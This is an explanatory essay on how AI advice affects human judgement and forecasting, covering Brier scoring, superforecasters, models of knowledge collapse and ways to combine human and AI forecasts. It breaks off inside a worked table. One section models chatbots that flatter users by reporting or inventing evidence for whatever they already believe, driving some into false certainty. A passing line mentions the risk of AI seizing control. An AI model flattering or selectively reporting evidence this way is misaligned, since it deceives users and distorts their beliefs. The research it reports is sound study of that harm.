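# Human Judgement and Forecasting in the Early Years of Advanced AI

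## What sound judgement is and how it is measured

People act on beliefs they cannot yet check, such as whether a war will spread, a drug will work or a borrower will repay. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared expert intuition with simple statistical formulas using the same data, and found that the formulas almost always did as well or better. Later comparisons in medicine, psychology and finance mostly had the same result, as Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) recount in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Each of those formulas did one narrow task, whereas the large language models behind today's AI systems (programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose) will attempt almost any question and give reasons for their answers. Whether people judge better or worse with access to such systems depends on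 what one counts as good judgement and how one measures it.

The early years of advanced AI are the period in which people still make the main decisions while AI systems supply a growing share of the advice, writing, news and forecasts that inform them. The period would end if people handed over those decisions too. Forecasting is already well into this period. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that human forecasters use AI for much of the research for a prediction, and that an AI system had just won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time. Cost also encourages the use of AI. A forecast from a group of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI forecasting firm, offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

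### Epistemic capacity

Epistemic capacity is the ability of a person or group to reach accurate, well-calibrated beliefs and to correct them when they are wrong. ("Well-calibrated" means, roughly, that confidence matches how often one turns out to be right.)

A single person's sound judgement depends on knowledge and habits of thought. A team also needs a way to combine what its members know, and able people can do this badly. They may leave the work to the most conscientious member, copy one another's conclusions in sequence, or overlook a fact that only one of them knows. One condition under which discussion helps, according to Mellers and colleagues, is that the more accurate members are also the more confident ones beforehand. Teams defer to confident members, especially among strangers, so discussion will often make a team's judgement worse when its least informed member is the most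 confident.

Most people cannot check most of what they believe, so a society's epistemic capacity depends on the institutions that produce and pass on information. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses the term epistemic security for a society's ability to avert threats to the processes behind reliable information. A newer definition from Demos, a British think tank, emphasises a society's collective ability to produce and exchange trustworthy information. Epistemic capacity includes both of these, as well as a society's ability to discover that it was wrong and change course.

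Three parts of sound judgement are worth measuring separately, because one can improve while another gets worse. Current accuracy is how close a person's beliefs are to the truth today, with whatever help they have. Unaided skill is how well they would judge without that help. Error correction is whether they notice and fix mistakes, their own or their adviser's. Suppose a junior analyst starts drafting her assessments with an AI system. Her assessments may improve at once, but she may also fail to learn the trade, and she may not notice when the system is badly wrong. Scoring her assisted work measures only her current accuracy. Measuring her unaided skill requires scoring her work without the system. Measuring error correction requires giving her wrong advice to see whether she catches it, or new evidence against her view to see whether she revises it.

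Error correction is especially important because the other parts of sound judgement depend on it in the long run. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) raises the worry that if the ways people form beliefs get bad enough, people may no longer have the judgement to recognise better ways and switch to them. No one has observed this happening on the scale of a society, but the argument is a reason to treat a loss of error correction as worse than an equal loss of accuracy.

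### Three routes from AI to human judgement

AI can advise a person who then makes the decision, and the result depends on whether she follows good advice and rejects bad advice. AI can also do the thinking in a person's place, by writing the analysis or producing the probability that the person passes on. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares this with having a language model write one's essay, because the person who typed the prompt misses the thinking that drafting requires, however good the essay is. Finally, AI can change the information everyone reads, including people who never use an AI system, by writing or selecting articles, summaries and posts.

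Advice and substitution differ by degree, and the same person may move between them several times in an afternoon. But the three routes put different parts of epistemic capacity at risk. Advice first affects current accuracy. Substitution can leave accuracy high for years while unaided skill declines. Changes to shared information are hard to study because they reach a whole population at once, which may leave no unexposed group for comparison. We can therefore infer little about the other two routes from evidence about one.

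### Why researchers use forecasts

A forecast here means a probability attached to a question with a definite answer and a deadline. For example, one tournament asked forecasters whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish rebel leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. Once the deadline has passed and the outcome is known, the question is resolved, and anyone can score the forecasts on it.

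Most ordinary talk about the future isn't open to this kind of check. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and that forecasters in trouble have two standard defences: the event almost happened, or it still will. Vagueness can also mislead listeners. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against, but President Kennedy took it to mean much better odds.

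Forecasts are also useful for assessing AI advisers. Harford notes that human experts and language models are both good at producing plausible explanations. Asking them a question whose answer nobody yet knows tests whether they understand the subject. People, crowds and AI systems can all be asked the same question and scored by the same rule.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

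Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, and every score on a yes-or-no question is double the figure above. Many tournament papers keep that version, so a reader who compares a 0.2 from one paper with a 0.2 from another can be wrong by a factor of two. All scores below are on the 0–1 scale.

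Brier wanted a rule that forecasters could not profit from gaming, and the squared gap has this property. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when q equals p. So someone who believes the chance is 70% does best, on average, by stating 70%. If the chance really is 70%, stating 70% gives her an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

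Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. It is a real virtue, and a forecaster can have it while being of almost no use. Take ten days on which it rains three times, the proportion in Brier's own example. Someone who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and cannot help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. What is missing has the confusing name of resolution (nothing to do with resolved questions), which is the degree to which a forecaster gives different probabilities to occasions that turn out differently. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the relation between them:

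Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability.

Variability depends only on how often the event occurs, and for three wet days in ten it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

| Forecasts over ten days, three of them wet | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% on five days that include all the wet ones, 0% on the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
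| 100% on the wet days, 0% on the dry | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

The last three forecasters in the table are all perfectly calibrated. A claim that an adviser, human or machine, is "well calibrated" is therefore less informative than it sounds unless the reader also knows how far the adviser's forecasts depart from the base rate.

A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of their judgement, because luck evens out only over many questions. In September 2011 tournament organisers asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, the usual frequency of such events over four months, and sensibly lowered the figure as time ran out. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a score of 0.72 on that question,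 worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone.

### The human standards of comparison

To judge whether AI improves forecasts, we need to know how well people forecast without it, and that depends heavily on which people. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting expert predictions after noticing in the 1980s that highly regarded analysts of the Cold War disagreed on fundamentals. His 2005 book reported about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Popular accounts reduced this to the claim that experts do barely better than dart-throwing chimps. Tetlock and colleagues later cautioned that he had promised the experts anonymity and there was no contest to win, so the study captured typical effort rather than the best that people can do.

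Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting the answers to hundreds of geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. After the first year, its organisers put the top 2% of their volunteers, 60 people, into five teams of twelve. They were the first superforecasters, a term for people whose track records in scored tournaments place them among the most accurate forecasters, whatever their credentials.

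As a group, the 60 superforecasters did not fall back to the average, although sceptics had put their results down to luck and expected them to. In the second year, they scored about 0.13 on forecasts from a question's first week, against 0.20 for trained volunteers in ordinary teams, and 0.04 against 0.08 on forecasts from the last week. AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% of individual superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Accounts differ on the size of their advantage in days. AI Impacts says superforecasters forecasting 300 days ahead beat regular forecasters forecasting 100 days ahead, while the Hindustan Times, citing a 2015 paper, gives 300 days against 60.

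Superforecasters' scores reflect error correction as well as talent and initial insight. Superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question on average, against 1.6 in regular teams, and they worked with other top performers. Revising mattered a good deal in this tournament. Among volunteers in general, forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the period a question was open came true only about 70% of the time, which Mellers and colleagues attributed to a failure to update.

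A crowd forecast is a single probability made by combining many people's forecasts, for instance by taking the median. Combining forecasts helps because individual mistakes partly cancel, but it helps less when people share the same mistake. The Good Judgment Project's best method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the result further from 50%, so that an average of 70% might become 90%. It made this adjustment because forecasters who hold different pieces of evidence are each too cautious compared with someone who has all of it. The method beat the plain average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%. An AI system that "beats the crowd" may have beaten a method like this one or only the much less accurate plain average.

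Prediction markets offer a third standard. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.60 implies a 60% chance. In the tournaments, the best polls did as well as markets or better when their forecasts were combined using the best methods. Market prices also increasingly reflect AI forecasts. FutureSearch, for example, has been betting on the exchange Kalshi since June 2026 wherever its AI disagrees with the price. Someone comparing an AI forecast with the market may therefore be comparing it partly with other AI forecasts.

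### Where forecasting falls short as a test

Most scored questions close quickly. Those in the first two years of the IARPA tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and the Metaculus Cup runs for four months. Many of the decisions people care about most depend on what happens over five or twenty years. Good short-range scores are weak evidence of accuracy over such periods, because in Tetlock's earlier study expert accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Tetlock proposes breaking a large, slow question into a cluster of precise, faster ones that bear on it. This seems sensible, though part of the difficulty then lies in choosing the right questions.

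Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score for a different reason. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but her expected Brier score is worse than an accurate forecaster's by less than 0.0001. No tournament of realistic size would detect that difference, even though the error could determine whether a government prepares.

A forecasting score does not settle which outcomes are worth wanting. A forecast can estimate the probability that a curfew will reduce burglaries by a tenth, but people must still decide whether that reduction justifies the curfew. Philosophy and ethics mostly lack outcomes to check against. Forethought is hopeful that ways of reasoning that succeed on checkable questions will carry over to these fields, but it is hard to see how anyone could confirm this without such outcomes. Much policy argument also depends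 on what would have happened under a different choice, which no one can observe. A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts, as when a prominent prediction that a bank will fail helps cause the failure.

Finally, the intelligence community chose the questions in the IARPA tournament, so the forecasters' scores don't measure their ability to come up with good questions. A forecaster who never considered a pandemic would lose no points if no one asked about one. Mellers and colleagues treat the ability to pose a revealing question as a separate skill, possibly a very valuable one, and call for research on how to measure it.

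## Arguments and models about AI's effect on human belief

AI systems have not been advising people long enough for anyone to observe their lasting effect on a society's beliefs. Expectations about that effect therefore depend heavily on arguments and mathematical models, which are only as reliable as their assumptions.

### Forethought's argument

The broadest argument, in a 2026 essay by the research organisation Forethought, begins with the ways AI could help. AI can think more cheaply and quickly than people, and it can spread knowledge, much of which now stays within specialist communities. AI tools could trace where a claim came from or give officials good forecasts on demand.

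AI could also make reasoning worse without anyone intending it. Technology may change the world faster than people can follow, even with AI's help. In fields where answers are hard to check, plausible but wrong text may pile up faster than anyone can sort through it. People may keep using an early, flawed advisory tool because they already trust it.

Some people will also use AI to distort beliefs on purpose, as governments and industries have long done by other means (Forethought's examples include Soviet propaganda and the tobacco lobby). If most people come to see the world through a few AI systems, whoever adjusts those systems can influence them all at once. A company could also bias a model's advice unintentionally, for example by using its own profits as part of the training signal.

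Few people would dispute any of this, and so far it implies only that the outcome is uncertain. The argument also depends on the premise that good and bad conditions reinforce themselves. Sound tools help people choose sounder ones, but people could also lose the judgement to recognise better methods, which was Forethought's earlier worry. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution as an example of good conditions reinforcing themselves, and cults that cut members off from doubting relatives as an example of bad ones doing so. AI adds another feedback loop, because developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. If all this is right, a small change now, for better or worse, could have large effects later.

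However, a feedback loop makes the starting direction decisive only if reinforcement outpaces correction, at least for a while. Suppose a one-unit lead in the quality of a society's reasoning produces, through better tools, a half-unit lead a decade later. The lead then halves every decade and soon becomes negligible. If the one-unit lead instead produces a 1.2-unit lead, the lead keeps growing.

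Forethought concedes that several forces work against the corruption of people's beliefs. A propagandist who goes further needs more accomplices and provokes more opposition. People adapt to deception by growing suspicious and finding new ways to check what they are told. Beliefs can also become only so accurate or inaccurate, since no one can forecast perfectly, and people with enough false beliefs eventually run into reality or into foreigners who tell them otherwise. Forethought replies that AI can do the accomplices' work, that it changes people's surroundings faster than they can adapt, and that it may cut them off from outside sources.

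The reply about speed is the weakest of these, because the people who adapt will have AI too. A newspaper facing automated propaganda, for example, can automate its checking. Forethought allows for this in a footnote. It suggests that the danger may be greater on the bad side, because institutions respond slowly to closed information bubbles, whereas tools that trace provenance could hold up well because provenance is hard to fake. The reply about accomplices is stronger, because their reluctance was a check that worked even when nobody else had noticed the problem. But Forethought does not estimate the size of any of these forces, so its argument gives good reason to take runaway change seriously but does little to show how likely it is.

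### Fields with slow feedback

One reader of the essay objected that AI already thinks faster than people and knows more than any of them, yet this has helped surprisingly little outside mathematics and coding. For example, the reader said, a person can ask an AI to think hard about whether a paper from an unfamiliar field reaches reasonable conclusions, but can't trust the answer. The reader had seen almost no improvement in this, while AI had improved greatly at mathematics and coding.

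The proposed explanation is that developers improve models fastest on tasks where a computer can check each attempt immediately, such as whether a program passes its tests. No such check exists for an argument in ethics or a thirty-year strategy. Persuasion is more like coding because, as Lukas Finnveden observed in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. On this view, AI will speed up technology and manipulation, giving people more problems to judge, but will do much less to improve their judgement.

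One reply is that language models are weak mainly at monitoring their own reasoning, and that researchers are improving this in several ways. That may prove right, but it is a forecast. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* largely grants the objection, warning that weak methods in hard-to-check fields could prevent people from building good tools, or lead them to build tools highly optimised for slightly the wrong thing, with no way to notice. It cites Wei Dai, who has written about the danger of basing enormous decisions on mistaken philosophy, such as handing the future to digital minds that aren't conscious.

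The objection weakens Forethought's hopeful premise but not its conclusion, since changing direction matters more if the default direction is bad. It also makes progress at forecasting more informative than progress at mathematics. Forecasters do eventually get feedback, but it arrives months later and the questions are messy, so forecasting is closer than mathematics to the kind of judgement in doubt.

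### Fact-checking without shared trust

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a future in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a few years. They expect AI to help people cope by checking facts and building a record of good forecasts, and they point to Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts.

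Ben Norman doubts that such tools would keep working in the conditions they are meant for. He argues that Community Notes works because users who disagree about facts still mostly agree about what counts as evidence. If discoveries overturned basic beliefs every few months, that agreement might disappear. A forecasting system could earn trust through its record, but people would not have time to wait for it to build one. He also doesn't expect frightened people to choose accurate systems over comforting ones. In a later note to *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, he called much of his language overly dramatic. He was 70% confident that a severe breakdown would accompany explosive AI progress, but only 30% confident in his specific claims, so much of his confidence in the conclusion must rest on something other than those claims.

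People do trust expertise they can't check. Norman himself notes that most passengers don't understand how aeroplanes fly. If a track record takes time to build, that is a reason to start early. Finnveden suggests that institutions with different political affiliations each verify an AI system's methods, so that most people have a verifier they already trust.

A comment on Forethought's essay raises a version of the worry that these replies don't address. Convincing fakes may do harm even if no one believes them, because people correctly conclude that they can't tell what is true, stop trying, and say whatever keeps them in good standing with their own group. Better fact-checking would not help such people unless something also made them want to know the truth again.

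### The case for acting early

Not all of Finnveden's other reasons for early work require a runaway loop. One is that people will more readily support a new method of inquiry before they know what it will conclude. They tend to expect it to confirm what they already think, and they may oppose it once it has contradicted them. An independent evaluator of AI truthfulness would therefore be easier to set up before its findings had embarrassed anyone.

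Another reason is that AI companies might either keep improving their systems' forecasting and strategic analysis or put nearly everything into technical research. Finnveden can imagine both, but admits that this might only reflect his ignorance. It could also matter whether companies, governments and opposition parties get powerful analytical tools at about the same time, because each can then keep a check on the others.

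He thinks most of the risk of AI systems seizing control comes from mistakes that almost nobody in power wants to make. He writes that his estimate of that risk would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about it.

Early work is redundant if the same result would have come without it. Finnveden notes that this could happen because greater computing power may solve the problem without special effort, or because companies may already have strong commercial reasons to solve it, as they do for making AI better at carrying out tasks. He thought neither would apply to experiments on which forms of argument help people reach the truth when answers are hard to verify, or to using AI to write and resolve forecasting questions in bulk. The case for the forecasting work has probably weakened, because firms that sell AI forecasts and bet on them now have their own reasons to do it. His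 proposals about rules look more durable, because more computing power will not create an independent evaluator or stop a company from paying for favourable treatment in an AI system's answers.

### When advice replaces learning

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model one self-reinforcing loop in full. Each person in the model must have both general knowledge, which everyone needs, and the facts of her own case. A doctor, for example, must know how a disease works and what is wrong with a particular patient. In the model, the facts of the case are worthless without the general knowledge.

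Learning takes effort, and the same effort both solves a person's own problem and adds to shared knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug does it to get her own system working, but she also learns something that other programmers could use. Her contribution to shared knowledge is too small to benefit her, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. In the basic model, the AI advises only on individual cases.

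Let X be the precision of a community's general knowledge (one divided by the variance of its error, so higher is better) and Y the precision of a person's knowledge of her own case. Her payoff is

G(X) × [a + b·G(Y)] − cost of effort,

where G is the probability that an estimate of a given precision lands close enough to the truth, and a and b are fixed weights. Her effort and the AI's accuracy both add to Y. Because G rises more and more slowly, an accurate AI leaves less for her own effort to add, and she learns less. The next generation then inherits general knowledge X′, given by

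1/X′ = 1/(X + kE) + d,

where E is everyone's effort together, k is how much general knowledge that effort yields, and d is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Less effort today means a smaller X′. Since G(X) multiplies the reward for effort, the next generation has less reason to learn, and the stock shrinks again.

Whether general knowledge falls all the way to zero depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. When X is small, changes in the world destroy knowledge in proportion to X², and G(X) is roughly proportional to the square root of X. If a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by ε%, effort shrinks in proportion to X^(ε/2). When ε is above 4, effort falls faster than X², so people no longer replace the knowledge that is lost, and general knowledge falls to zero. When ε is below 4, general knowledge recovers from any low point above zero.

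Above that threshold, a community can end up with plenty of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. The more accurate the AI, the more knowledge the community needs at the start to avoid losing it all, and beyond a certain accuracy it loses it all wherever it starts. This is a precise version of Forethought's premise. Below the threshold, the community doesn't lose all its general knowledge, but more accurate AI still reduces it, and under mild conditions welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls.

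Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who withholds AI advice until knowledge recovers, then deliberately blurs it to cap its accuracy. Where the trap exists and people share knowledge very widely, the best accuracy under their formulas is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse, so the cap would leave little room for error. Wider sharing of human knowledge looks like a safer remedy, because in the model it always raises welfare.

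The result depends on AI replacing the effort that creates general knowledge without creating enough of that knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check them, as in games and formal proofs. When they add such discoveries to the model, knowledge settles at a low level instead of zero. Their results also require that, as AI becomes more accurate, it does not improve the pooling of human knowledge too quickly.

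*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model for ruling out general knowledge made by AI, and points out that nobody has measured ε, which the trap depends on. *Your LLM needs a grandmother* objects that the generations in the model are identical and never overlap, so no elders pass on what they know. That objection seems right about total collapse. People who teach or do research regardless of incentives would add a steady flow of knowledge, which would enter the equation in the same way as AI discoveries and keep the stock above zero, though perhaps not far above.

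A measured ε well below 4 would rule out the trap but not the slower erosion. It would be strong evidence against the model as a whole if people with accurate AI advice kept contributing as much to shared knowledge as before. Early evidence suggests that they contribute less. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. That fits the model, but it could also happen if people stopped asking questions that the site had already answered.

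### When cheap answers narrow what people know

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, had earlier used the phrase "knowledge collapse" for a narrowing of the information that people draw on. He worries that this could happen even if AI produces nothing false. In an example that The Decoder reported, someone asks a language model what causes inflation and it answers "monetary policy", which is defensible but omits the other explanations.

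Peterson represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common views in the middle and rare ones in the tails. People learn by drawing samples from it. They can buy a draw from the whole curve at full price, or an AI-assisted draw from a version with the tails cut off at a discount. They choose whichever they expect to be more worthwhile. Public belief is estimated from the 100 most recent samples. As more people choose the AI-assisted draw, rare knowledge drops out of those samples and later learners underrate it. In the main version of the model, public belief ends up 2.3 times as far from the truth with a 20% discount as with no discount.

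Peterson's prediction depends on the assumptions that AI omits the tails and that the public forgets everything but the latest samples. The second assumption is pessimistic, since libraries keep books that nobody has opened for years. The first could fail if AI makes rare knowledge easier to find, which it may well do for a reader who asks for minority views. Peterson expects less harm if people keep seeking out unusual perspectives and if AI output represents the full range of knowledge. Evidence that people draw on a wider range of sources and ideas after they adopt AI would count against his prediction.

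This narrowing could be hard to detect. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which simulates AI systems that answer from web pages containing their own earlier answers, gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT to list the best films ever made and then writes an article based on the list herself. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, even though the model chose the films. Writers who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem, but AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

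*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn for themselves or copy from an AI that tracks the population's average. The simulations reproduced Rogers' paradox, an older result in which easy copying spreads but leaves the population no better off. In these simulations, the paradox disappeared when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer had failed.

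Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model an AI that learns from people's beliefs and then influences those beliefs in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across different settings. Separate systems trained on local or specialised data do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes it worse in at least one respect.

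### Flattery and the rational listener

The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. Many people blame sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models one person talking to one chatbot.

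The user in the model wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6.
3. With probability π, the chatbot flatters her by reporting evidence for the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly.
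4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and assumes that the report was honest.

Each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. With an honest chatbot, 60% of reports favour the truth. With a flattering one, the reports depend on what she already believes. These settings imply that once her belief in the false claim passes 0.4 + 0.1/π, more than half of the reports she hears will support it. If π is 0.5, this threshold is 60%, and a single misleading report is enough to raise her belief from 50% to 60%. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that puts π between 50% and 70% for leading models.

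They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of flattery, and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false claim. This happened very rarely with an honest chatbot. The rate was already significantly higher when the chatbot flattered the user 10% of the time (π = 0.1), and it reached 50% when the chatbot always flattered her. A chatbot that invented claims at random did less harm, because its errors did not depend on her opinions.

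Forcing the chatbot to report only true evidence reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the chatbot can still choose what to mention. In 64% of rounds, at least one of the two pieces of evidence favours the false claim, and a truthful chatbot that always flatters can report that piece to a user convinced of that claim. An impartial chatbot would report evidence for the false claim in 40% of rounds.

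The user described so far, the "ideal Bayesian" of the title, reasons flawlessly but from a false belief about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also simulate a user who knows the chatbot may flatter her and estimates how often it does so as they talk. This user is misled much less. When the chatbot can invent evidence, her rate of delusion is significantly above the honest baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, then declines as the flattery becomes obvious. A chatbot that can only select which truths to tell her misleads her more than one that can invent evidence, probably because she finds the selection harder to detect.

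But her risk is limited. Someone who starts at even odds and understands the chatbot correctly will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the chatbots she considers possible. Otherwise her confidence would not be calibrated. The high rates are for users who mistake flattery for honest evidence. Real people may resemble these users even after a warning. Two men in the published cases came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but spiralled anyway. Chandra and colleagues also point out that even small rates matter when a product has a billion users.

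The spiral results mostly from the assumption that all of the user's evidence comes through the chatbot. If she also asked a doctor or read a newspaper, she would get evidence that didn't depend on her own opinions, and enough of it would correct her false beliefs. There would be much less reason to accept the model if, in long experiments, people who talked to flattering chatbots became no more confident in false beliefs than people who discussed the same questions with impartial ones.

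## When combining human and AI forecasts helps

An AI forecast might serve as a second opinion for someone who already has a forecast from a market, a crowd or their own judgement. Whether it helps depends on how accurate it is and how much its errors differ from the first forecast's, because a second opinion can't correct a mistake it repeats. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI system together do better than either alone.

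The simplest way to combine two forecasts is to average them. Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The improvement of 0.01 is a quarter of the squared gap between the two forecasts. This holds for any two forecasts, whether or not the event happens, so averaging gains nothing when the forecasts are the same.

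In this example the average still does worse than the second person alone. Over many questions, averaging beats the better of two forecasters only if the difference between their scores is less than half the average squared gap between their forecasts. That requires the weaker forecaster to be closer to the truth on some questions.

### How many independent forecasters a crowd contains

Two forecasters have correlated errors if they tend to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction. Suppose N forecasters are equally accurate, their errors average zero with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average forecast then has variance

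σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

An average of M independent forecasters would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the crowd is worth:

M = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

| Error correlation ρ | 3 forecasters count as | 10 count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

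The limit is 1/ρ, so adding forecasters barely helps when their errors are strongly correlated. The formula also leaves out shared bias. If all the forecasters overestimate an event's probability by ten percentage points, their average will be ten points too high as well.

The last row of the table uses a figure for AI models from Spiro (2026), *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Spiro gave 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three older models from rival companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received the question with some background and returned only a probability. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Possible reasons for these shared errors include overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning. Spiro concludes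 that consulting all three models is barely better than consulting one.

### What the 0.77 measures

Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Part of every such error is luck in how the question turned out, and all three models share that luck. This can make forecasters look much more alike than they are, as a calculation that isn't in Spiro's paper shows. Suppose an event has a true chance of 30%, and two forecasters each state 30% plus some noise of their own, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Their mistakes are unrelated. But the variance of the outcome, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, enters both errors, while the noise adds only 0.15² = 0.0225 to each. Their errors therefore have a correlation of

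0.21 / (0.21 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.90.

So forecasters with entirely independent mistakes can have a higher error correlation than Spiro's three models. Averaging three such forecasters removes two thirds of their avoidable squared error, even though applying the effective-number formula to their raw errors would give only 1.07 effective forecasters.

Some of the 0.77 could be luck, and the Metaculus community forecast, which scored 0.084 on the same questions, allows a rough estimate of how much (again not Spiro's). No forecaster can expect to score below the randomness in the outcomes, so that randomness accounts for at most about 0.084. The models' errors had a variance of about 0.16, of which about 0.125 was shared by any two models. Subtracting 0.084 from both figures leaves about 0.04 of shared error out of 0.08, a correlation of about 0.5. If luck played a smaller part, the correlation would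 be higher.

The models therefore shared real mistakes, but the three together may have provided as much information as 1.5 independent sources. The estimate is rough, partly because some of the questions resolved as early as 2019, so the answers could have been in the models' training data. When Spiro dropped 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right, the raw correlation hardly changed, at 0.78.

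Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research on crowds. That comparison is informative only if the human figures also come from errors against yes-or-no outcomes. A better test would give people and models the same questions and measure their errors against a very good forecast instead of the outcome.

### How a weaker forecast can improve a stronger one

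Someone who has a market forecast can ask whether a model's forecast is more accurate, or whether combining the two would improve on the market forecast alone. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) shows that these questions can have different answers.

Let g be the market's forecast, f the model's and y the outcome. Write d = f − g for the disagreement between them and e = g − y for the market's error. A combined forecast moves some fraction w of the way from the market to the model, so it equals g + wd and its error is e + wd. Its average squared error, where E stands for an average over questions, is

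E[e²] + 2w·E[de] + w²·E[d²].

The first term is the market's own score. The rest is a quadratic in w, which is lowest at

w = −E[de] / E[d²],

where the score is better than the market's by

E[de]² / E[d²].

A model's usefulness therefore depends on the direction of its disagreements with the market as well as their size. If the model tends to be below the market when the market is too high, and above it when the market is too low, E[de] is negative and the best weight is positive. If E[de] is zero, the model adds nothing, however often it disagrees. If E[de] is positive, the best forecast moves away from the model's.

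Here is the calculation for four invented questions.

| Market g | Model f | Outcome y | d | e | Combined forecast (w = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.43 |

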